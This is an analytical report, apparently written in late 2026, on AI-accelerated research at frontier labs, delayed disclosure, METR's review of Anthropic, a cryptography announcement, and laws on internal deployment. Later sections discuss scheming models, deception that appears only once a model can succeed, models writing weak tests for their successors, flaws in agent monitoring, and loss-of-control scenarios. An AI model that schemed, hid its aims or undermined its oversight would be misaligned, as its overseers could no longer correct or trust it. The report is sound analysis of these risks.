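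The dispute is therefore about how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much of each step is spent waiting for chips or training, and how much each new model helps. The first is hard to measure until a lab has used up many ideas quickly, which no lab had done before 2026. METR found no strong diminishing returns so far, and Lorica reports that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that. The lack of an obvious bottleneck is useful evidence for 2027 but weak evidence about what happens at ten times the old pace, because limits that would matter then, such as the length of a training run, barely slow a lab that is only twice as fast.

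Computing power is still growing, which delays the point where chips run short. Kwa estimates that it roughly triples each year. In Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 a year even if AI helps no more than it does now. He calculates that an eightfold increase in compute over two years, together with an uplift of 3.5, would make progress about 5 times faster. But Cotra points out that labs have always needed more people and chips each year just to keep the same pace, so some of that increase would only prevent a slowdown.

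If Tadepalli is right that nearly half of the 2026 acceleration came from moving chips into research, Anthropic can keep doing this only until research has most of its chips. After that, the speed of research will again depend on how fast the company can buy more. That would produce a burst of progress in 2026 and slower acceleration from 2027. If AI itself caused most of the rise, the next models should keep it going whatever happens to the chips. Anthropic's data on how it divides its chips would show which explanation is right.

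*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in August 2025, experts and skilled forecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. METR estimates that little more than a year later, Anthropic was most of the way to doubling its old pace of progress, and the high end of METR's range is close to triple. The forecasters were asked about effective compute and METR measured benchmark scores, so neither group has been proved right or wrong yet.

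In the first case in the table, every step is the same size. Staff would find each model a little better than the last, as the argument supposes, and would have almost a month to get used to each of the first ten. The last ten would arrive about two days apart. Nobody can test a model properly in two days, let alone change how a laboratory works around it. Progress would still be continuous, but staff would learn what their models could do from summaries, much as outsiders do now, and would lose the gradual view they had at a factor of 2. If training runs keep steps at least two weeks apart, staff would keep pace, while the public would fall behind because its lags are fixed and releases are occasional.

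## What have the labs told outsiders, and how late?

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk from its models automating research was very low. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up of research. Outsiders had to piece together what happened in between from risk reports, system cards, a share prospectus and METR's reviews. Some of these described the company as it was a week earlier, and others models from several months before.

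### The February report and the May review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February and covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released to customers that month. Anthropic argued that these models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, the model had done poorly in METR's own tests and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field.

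Besides criticizing the staff survey described in the previous section, METR objected that Anthropic had argued mainly about whether a model could automate research, when AI could speed research up substantially well before it could do all of it. A company can truthfully report that its models can't do research alone while those models double the pace of its research. METR later estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising faster since October 2025. The acceleration had therefore probably begun about four months before the February report, though AI may not have been the main cause at that stage.

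METR also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which are measures that move early. A change in how researchers work takes months to show up in a finished model's test scores. It would show up much sooner in, for example, the number of experiments each researcher starts per week.

By the time METR's review of Opus 4.6 appeared, Anthropic's researchers had already replaced that model with a much stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, which staff had been using for at least nine weeks.

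Anthropic told the public more in June, in *When AI builds itself*. Its chart of code per contributor marks when eight models arrived, and for Mythos Preview it marks both the start of internal access and the later announcement. The two dates show that some of the rise in code came before outsiders knew about the model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report, which was 186 pages long, on 14 August. Most press coverage focused on the unreleased Model 2, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as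 low, but the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judged that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before.

METR received a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version gave a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

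The public sentence was true by the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was. A reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.9. In the earlier example, where a dangerous capability lies 24 months of progress at the old pace beyond its first sign and the lag is four months, a pace of 1.3 gives outsiders about 14 months of warning and a pace of 1.97 gives them about 8. An official who assumed 1.3 when the pace was 1.97 would therefore have about six months less than they expected.

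Anthropic had some reason for its wording. It believed the true number was probably lower than its central estimate, and publicly saying "roughly two" might have led people to conclude that the company had crossed a threshold when it didn't think it had. But it could have avoided both problems by publishing the estimate with its uncertainty, as it did for METR.

Anthropic published more numbers in its system cards in the autumn. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, Mowshowitz reports. Anyone who had followed these cards would not have been very surprised by METR's figure of 1.9 in November. But 1.5 was a minimum, and Anthropic's private best guess in August was just under 2. The figures may come from different measures, so readers can't tell whether the pace rose during those months or the published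 numbers were catching up with the private one.

### The threshold and the share sale

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic built it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards it needs at which level of danger. Cotra sets out the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when two conditions hold:

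1. It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition is harder to meet than a doubling of the average pace, because its baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate in that period had been 20 percent above the average, twice the average would be only about 1.7 times the fastest rate, which is short of the threshold.

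Two words in the definition, however, make the threshold easier to meet. "Plausibly" sets a low bar for the second condition, and "expects" means the company can cross the threshold based on a forecast, before any existing model has reached it.

In the first week of November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A company selling shares has to warn buyers about important risks, so this disclosure was less voluntary than the risk reports. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted evidence, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

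Anthropic next said, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later it amended the prospectus again to say that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true because the card is about one model, while the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

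Anthropic's statements to investors therefore went from "may imminently" to "have met" in about a week. Outsiders can infer little from that short interval about how fast anything changed inside the company. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If so, the company was about four months past it when it told investors. If the company is right that its current models still fall short, it told them early. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because the determination depends on forecasts of models that don't yet exist, and Anthropic removed forecasts, among other things, from METR's assessment.

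### What METR saw and couldn't publish

METR describes the access it got as unprecedented, and Brinsa adds that it exceeded the team's expectations. The material included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, test scores of unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts of how a future model would score. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could turn down individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

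Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published assessment also has no separate acceleration figures for the individual stages of training. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away what it had agreed to leave out.

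The missing estimates of algorithmic progress could best show whether the acceleration is real. They measure how much less computing a lab needs today to train a model as good as last year's, which comes close to measuring the research itself. The benchmark scores that METR could publish show only the end result. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration are also missing.

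Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged in a post that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

This reason is much stronger for figures about a particular stage of training than for totals. Figures for one stage could help a rival decide where to put its own researchers, and if rivals then speed up, everyone gets less warning. A person worried about the pace of AI could therefore favour the redactions. But knowing a total, such as that Anthropic's algorithms improved three times as fast as before, would not help a rival copy them, and Anthropic did let METR publish that its overall pace had about doubled. Outsiders can't judge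 how much of the redacted text was about particular stages, because it is secret.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had explained in September why such reliance is a problem. Cotra thought it premature for outside bodies to verify companies' safety claims, as people were proposing, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She argued that people can't develop standards if they have to accept opaque judgements.

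An auditor can approve a company's accounts without publishing the ledgers because accountants largely agree on how to add them up. But there are no agreed rules for measuring how fast a lab is improving its models, and METR's benchmark estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Other experts might have chosen different assumptions if they had seen the data.

Even publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That reading is reasonable, since METR said the hidden evidence was the most informative. But informative evidence can still leave a wide range, and METR would not have been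 surprised by a figure of 1.3.

METR disclosed two facts that affect how far readers should trust it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its dependence on that access gives it a reason to be gentle, though in this case it published the criticism anyway.

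Anthropic also dropped part of the plan before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR was going to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which would have shown whether safety research was getting a steady share while everything else sped up.

### How old the news was

METR's review of the August risk report shows how a careful process can produce late information. METR judged the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and published its review on 5 November, 113 days (3.7 months) later. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, its models improved in that time by as much as they used to in 7.4 months. At 1.3 times the old pace the figure would be 4.8 months, and at 3 times it would be 11 months.

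The same calculation for other disclosures gives very different ages, here with a speed-up factor of 2:

| What outsiders learned | As of | Published | Calendar months | Old months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | 29 October | 5 November | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's own account of its July models | 15 July | 14 August | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| That Anthropic privately thought a factor above 2 plausible | 14 August | 5 November | 2.7 | 5.5 |
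| METR's judgement of the July models | 15 July | 5 November | 3.7 | 7.4 |

The estimate of Anthropic's pace was a week old, counting from the last day of METR's access, so outside evaluation can be fast. The judgement about July was old because METR published it with the eleven-week assessment it was part of. The gap in the third row is the most troubling because closing it required no research, since Anthropic had already written the sentence when it published a different one.

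Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. If progress doubled in pace, a six-month gap between reports would cover what used to be a year's progress, and the outside review arrives later still. Mowshowitz noted in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

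Some delays begin before the company knows there is a problem. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised its view of that risk after discovering the gap. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have helped, because Anthropic did not know about the gap for most of that time.

### What other companies opened up

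Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, apart from removals marked in the text, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

The contrast with November probably has more to do with the subject being disclosed than with the companies. A lab gives away little of commercial value by disclosing whether its agents might misbehave. Evidence about how fast its research is going, and why, comes much closer to showing competitors how to do the same. If that is right, companies will be least open about the speed-up factor, the number outsiders most need to work out how much warning they have.

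OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how it controls its agents. They spent three weeks inside the company and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

In July, OpenAI published the rising share of its research compute that goes to running coding models, and in September it published the number of workdays its agents worked. Both figures show that staff use AI far more than they did, but outsiders can't use them to calculate how much faster the models are improving. Anthropic's comparison of its models' scores over time is more useful, despite the scores' weaknesses, because it measures the result of the research.

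Outsiders can compare Anthropic's public sentence of August with its private one only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR describe the difference. They can calculate the 113 days only because METR could name the date of the models it had judged. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from this record that Anthropic is the most evasive company, since a company that had published nothing about its research would have left no wording or dates to examine. Almost everything outsiders knew in November about how much AI was speeding up research at the leading labs came from what companies had chosen to reveal or what employees had said.

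## Who is caught by surprise, and what harm does it do?

A disclosure can shock one group even if another already knows its contents. The general public first heard in December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography then in use, but the US government already knew.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had made the discoveries separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so only the ability to find them was new.

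People learned about the discoveries in roughly this order:

| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| On unpublished dates, soon after the discoveries | The US government | The weaknesses themselves |
| By 2 December | Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure | Some of the details |
| 2 December | The public | That unnamed American AI companies had found something |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid |
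| 3 December | Readers of the *Financial Times* | That Anthropic and OpenAI were responsible |
| 5 December | The public | Confirmation from both companies |

The companies say they told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency heard from its American partner through classified channels. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on 2 December that his company knew about the matter but couldn't yet give all the details.

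The public first heard from the NSA, the US agency that both breaks codes and protects government secrets, in a joint statement with two other agencies. They wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call that day. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't confirm that the discoveries were theirs until three days later, after the *Financial Times* had reported it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

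The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They didn't say why, but they presumably withheld the methods because banks and websites need time to switch algorithms, and an attacker who knew the methods could use them first. That reason doesn't explain the missing dates as well, and without them outsiders can't calculate the disclosure lag. If "recent months" means two months, a lab working at twice the old pace has since made what used to be four months of progress, or a year's worth if it means six.

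With so little information, experts guessed at what had been found, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their theories on 4 December. Prince advised people to assume that the discoveries affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard that one such curve was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Many also confused the secret findings with a paper that Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the paper did not threaten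 anything in use.

The announcement surprised most people, including some specialists. Edoardo Persichetti, a university researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was rare and that he was "fairly surprised". People who closely followed the labs' publications had an earlier sign. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July, describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. If July was the first public sign, outsiders had less than five months' warning, and none if the labs had already made their later discoveries by then.

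The labs may have been surprised too. They had planned to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography "several years out", and now aim for the first half of 2027. A company that had expected this would probably have started earlier. Models can get slightly better at mathematics with each version, but a given model either finds a weakness or doesn't, so steady progress inside a lab can produce results that are sudden for everybody. The December announcement was sudden both for this reason and because the disclosure came late.

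### What each group loses

Regulators have less time to act and lose the cheaper options. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. It could cost far more and take important systems down. Industry was already switching to post-quantum cryptography, but thought it had much longer. The European Commission said a day after the American warning that it shared the concern, and the German authorities didn't rule out shortening their deadlines, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026).

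People who know early can still disagree about how fast to act. The British agency, which had confidential information, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, which was more than three years later than the labs' target. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expected only states to be able to exploit the discovery.

If a lab tells only the security services, the officials who would have to act may not find out. The NSA has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, since it can use them for spying. Soghoian notes that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself. He adds that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. NIST, the standards agency that tells civilians which algorithms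 to use, published a short statement late on 3 December that didn't name any.

The public forms its opinions from older models, as Anthropic's customers did in April 2026. A model can harm people who have never heard of it. METR gives the example of image generators without the usual restrictions, which can produce realistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know this have less reason to distrust a suspicious photograph, so anyone with access can fool them more easily. METR also argues that the public needs to understand what is coming in order to prepare or have a say.

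Late and incomplete news can also make people overreact. Whitehouse felt the need to say that the public "should not worry about their bank account security". Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both statements were reasonable on 3 December, but a reader who saw either one alongside Prince's post could not tell how worried to be.

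Rivals at the frontier are probably surprised least. Companies that train similar models with similar amounts of computing tend to reach similar abilities at about the same time, and they also hear rumours and hire each other's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses separately within the same few months, although outsiders don't know whether they found the same ones. A rival can still underestimate a lead if it counts only the months. If one company is working at four times the old pace, a three-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace.

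Followers, such as smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, depend more on what the leaders release, because they learn by using the best models and often by distilling them. A leader can keep its strongest model private and sell only a cheaper one distilled from it, so that followers can learn only from the weaker model. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones wouldn't show this, because it is measured only on released models. Holding followers back would leave fewer groups able to build dangerous systems, but also fewer able to challenge the leaders.

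Outside safety researchers study systems that companies have already replaced. Suppose a company releases a model four months after its staff get it, and a researcher needs six months to study it and publish. By publication, the model is ten months old, and if automation has doubled the pace of research, the company has since made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. The researcher's methods may still be useful, but a measurement of how often the old model misbehaves may not apply to the new one.

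Even a current model can differ from the version used inside the company. Stix and colleagues point out that internal systems may have different safeguards, tools and permissions. For example, somebody who tests the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 may get answers from the older Opus 4.8 instead, because of a safeguard that doesn't restrict staff in the same way. Outside researchers can therefore find the customer version safe without learning much about an internal agent with access to the company's code.

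### What researchers expected

Many AI researchers expected this gap to grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, unseen by the public.

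The researchers were less united on whether AI companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies would sell weaker versions. That last possibility is closest to what happened in 2026, when Anthropic sold strong models while its staff relied on an unreleased one.

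Twelve of the interviews included the argument that releasing a model would help competitors, and ten included the argument that chips used for customers can't be used for research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten interviews included the opposite argument, that companies need revenue and investors too badly to hold models back. A start-up founder thought people overestimated the likelihood of secrecy, since the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

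The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who had already thought about self-improving AI were probably more likely to accept. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories, so the exact counts depend partly on its accuracy. The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers found persuasive in 2025 than of how common each view was.

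The same progress would surprise some researchers more than others. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former lab employee attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. An academic said that talking about an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". However, people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and labs have a financial reason to exaggerate. The doubling that METR estimated a year later fits the lab researchers' expectations better, but it doesn't show that AI can fully automate the research.

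### Who is left to catch the mistakes?

The most serious harm critics expect is that outsiders will be unable to correct a lab's mistakes. If only the lab knows about a dangerous capability, the only people who can catch mistakes are a small group with something to gain from continuing the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, predicts that during a secret AGI project only "a few dozen people" would be responsible for judging whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it wouldn't. He expects arguments with equally high stakes in an AGI project, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation",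 because nobody has laws of cognition that would predict a trained system's goals.

His argument depends on the difference between flaws that a system will let people find and repair and flaws that lead it to resist correction, for example by hiding its real aims during tests. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, he argues, a single flaw of the second kind could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few such flaws.

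Limiting a model to a small group makes it easier to keep secret, but also makes its flaws more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose each person who studies a model has a 1 percent chance of noticing a subtle flaw. If they work independently, there is a 74 percent chance that 30 people all miss it, but only about a 5 percent chance that 300 people do. The 1 percent figure is invented. Colleagues also use the same tests and share many assumptions, so 30 insiders would probably do worse than this calculation suggests.

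Insiders overlooked problems in 2026, such as an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguard and weaknesses that outside reviewers found in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Neither example shows that an unnoticed flaw would be catastrophic.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the evaluation group Apollo Research, describe two ways internal use could go badly wrong. The first is loss of control. A company could unknowingly automate its research with AI systems that scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The work would give these systems access to computing power and to the training of their successors. If the company also used them in place of its safety researchers, they would be judging whether systems like themselves were safe.

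The second scenario is concentration of power, which could happen even if the AI does what it is told. A company that sped up its own research enormously could gain economic and political power that nobody outside had noticed or could limit, and democratic institutions could break down as a result, gradually or abruptly. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted. For instance, they might worry about being put on trial for reckless decisions and ask their AI systems how to avoid it.

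### Can the insiders learn as they go?

If progress inside the lab is gradual, the staff work with a long series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, and can learn from the failures of one before building the next. They don't have to get everything right with a single, unfamiliar system. One lab researcher in the interviews rejected the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody one day tries self-improvement and it suddenly works. The researcher expected a more gradual change, and also said that the company's leaders openly discussed the dangers.

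Companies did learn in this way in 2026, when OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic began reviewing a model's alignment before making it available to staff generally. Neither company needed the public to know about the model to do this, although the hack affected an outside organisation that might have reported it anyway.

Withholding can also prevent harm. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their cryptographic methods in December, attackers could probably have used them before defenders finished switching encryption across the whole internet. Even METR, which wants companies to be more open, compares disclosing AI capabilities to disclosing unpatched software flaws, which responsible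 researchers don't announce immediately.

But companies can keep a method from attackers without barring every independent expert from the model. The December case was a compromise. Government specialists in two countries had confidential information, while academic cryptographers mostly stayed silent or guessed. Soghoian understands that those who knew were sworn to secrecy. The compromise protected the public from attackers, but the public had to rely on a few officials and the companies themselves.

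The claim that insiders can learn is weaker when the models being checked also do the research. Suppose a company's current model writes the tests for the next one, runs them and summarises the results. If the current model tends to overlook some type of failure, its tests will miss it too, and the next model may learn the same tendency from training data that the current one has filtered. Each step would still be small, but people would no longer be examining it, and the staff would see a smooth series of good results.

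The number of agents makes this harder to avoid. If 1,000 people supervised the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had in August 2026, each agent would get about 16 minutes of attention in an eight-hour day. With ten times as many agents and the same staff, each would get about a minute and a half. People could still check samples of the work, or have an older model they trusted watch the newer ones, but the older model would become less able to judge the work as the newer ones improved.

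Scheming is the hardest case. The hope is that early attempts at deception would be clumsy, so a company would catch them in models too weak to do much damage and learn what to look for. This is the best reason to value gradual progress, but it would fail if a model deceived its makers only once it was good enough to succeed, because there would be no clumsy attempts to learn from. Even if a company caught an early attempt and trained the model until the deception disappeared from its tests, the model might have stopped deceiving or might have got better at hiding it.

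In late 2026, people still closely directed most of Anthropic's research, so its staff could probably still learn from one model to the next. How long that lasts depends on how much of the checking they hand over to AI. That can change faster than a model's abilities, because a company under pressure can decide to review less work from one week to the next.

Gradual progress inside a lab gives much less protection against the concentration of power, because the people inside would understand what was happening. The danger would come from how they chose to use the AI while nobody outside knew enough to object.

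## Do the laws reach models used only inside a company?

Existing laws cover these models only in part. Since January 2026, California has required large AI companies to report to the state on risks from models they use internally, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers such models, and Congress has passed no law on them. Companies that must report decide most of what goes into their reports, and they usually report every three months on models they may improve every week.

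### Why duties tend to start at release

Governments regulate most products when they go on sale. A prototype toy with a sharp edge can't hurt a child until it leaves the factory, so the sale is a convenient time to inspect it. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws inherited this approach from product law. It assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, and that the danger comes from people outside using it. But staff use a model that does AI research while they are still improving it, and it can do damage from inside the company because it may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. A law that applies only at sale would never cover such a model if the company didn't sell it.

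Some industries face regulation earlier. American drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a drug on people, and the nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. Stix and colleagues compared AI with several such industries, focusing mostly on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, where rules limit who may handle a substance inside the company. They also concluded from more than 20 AI laws and proposals that "deploy" could mean more than public release in most of them. Courts might not accept that reading, and it doesn't work for California or New York, where deploying a model means giving it to a third party. Both states wrote separate rules for internal use.

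### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report on a new model only when it gives the model to outsiders. The rules on internal use apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. Such a company must publish a general framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

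The law doesn't define "extensively". Suppose a company gives its best model to 30 researchers, who run thousands of copies of it. The company could argue that use by 30 people out of several thousand isn't extensive, even if those copies do most of its AI research. Charnock and colleagues add that the law doesn't specify what information about internal models a company has to disclose. A summary could therefore leave out how fast the company's research is going.

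The public doesn't get these summaries. California accepts them confidentially and exempts them from its public records law, according to GovBuddy's digest of the bill. State officials may pass them on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

SB 53 also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and to state whether internal use was involved. Large companies must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on the investigation's findings. Kwon and Casper note that the whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices that research is going four times as fast as before may not be covered.

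Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed a substantially amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

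The amended act has almost the same rules on internal use as SB 53, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined "extensively". It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but it has no whistleblower protection. It covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. That office can write detailed rules, which could perhaps define "extensive" use or prescribe what a summary must contain.

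New York caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company that valued secrecy could easily afford the fine, although it might worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

Illinois has gone slightly further. The lawyer Zhang Ying writes in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the state's AI safety act lists development itself among the events that trigger regulation. But the main disclosure duties still start at deployment, and the act regulates earlier stages only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and a yearly outside audit.

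The federal government opposes all of these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### The European Union's definitions

Whether the AI Act covers internal use depends on how several of its definitions fit together. The Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, which is the trained network, and an AI system, which is a model with the tools and interface that make it usable. Once a company places one of the most capable models "on the market", it must assess the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

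Zhang argues in the Huxiu analysis that the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models leave out unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, which doesn't happen if the model never leaves the company.

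The argument that the Act covers internal models starts with its rules on AI systems. The Act applies to a company that puts a system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Staff can't do much with a bare model, so the company turns it into a system by connecting it to code, tools and computers. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats the model inside such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that companies use internally. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and calls the matter an open question.

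Whether the Act applies also depends on location. It covers systems that a company puts into service in the EU, users established there, and systems whose output people use there. A lab whose researchers all work in California would have a better case that the Act doesn't cover it.

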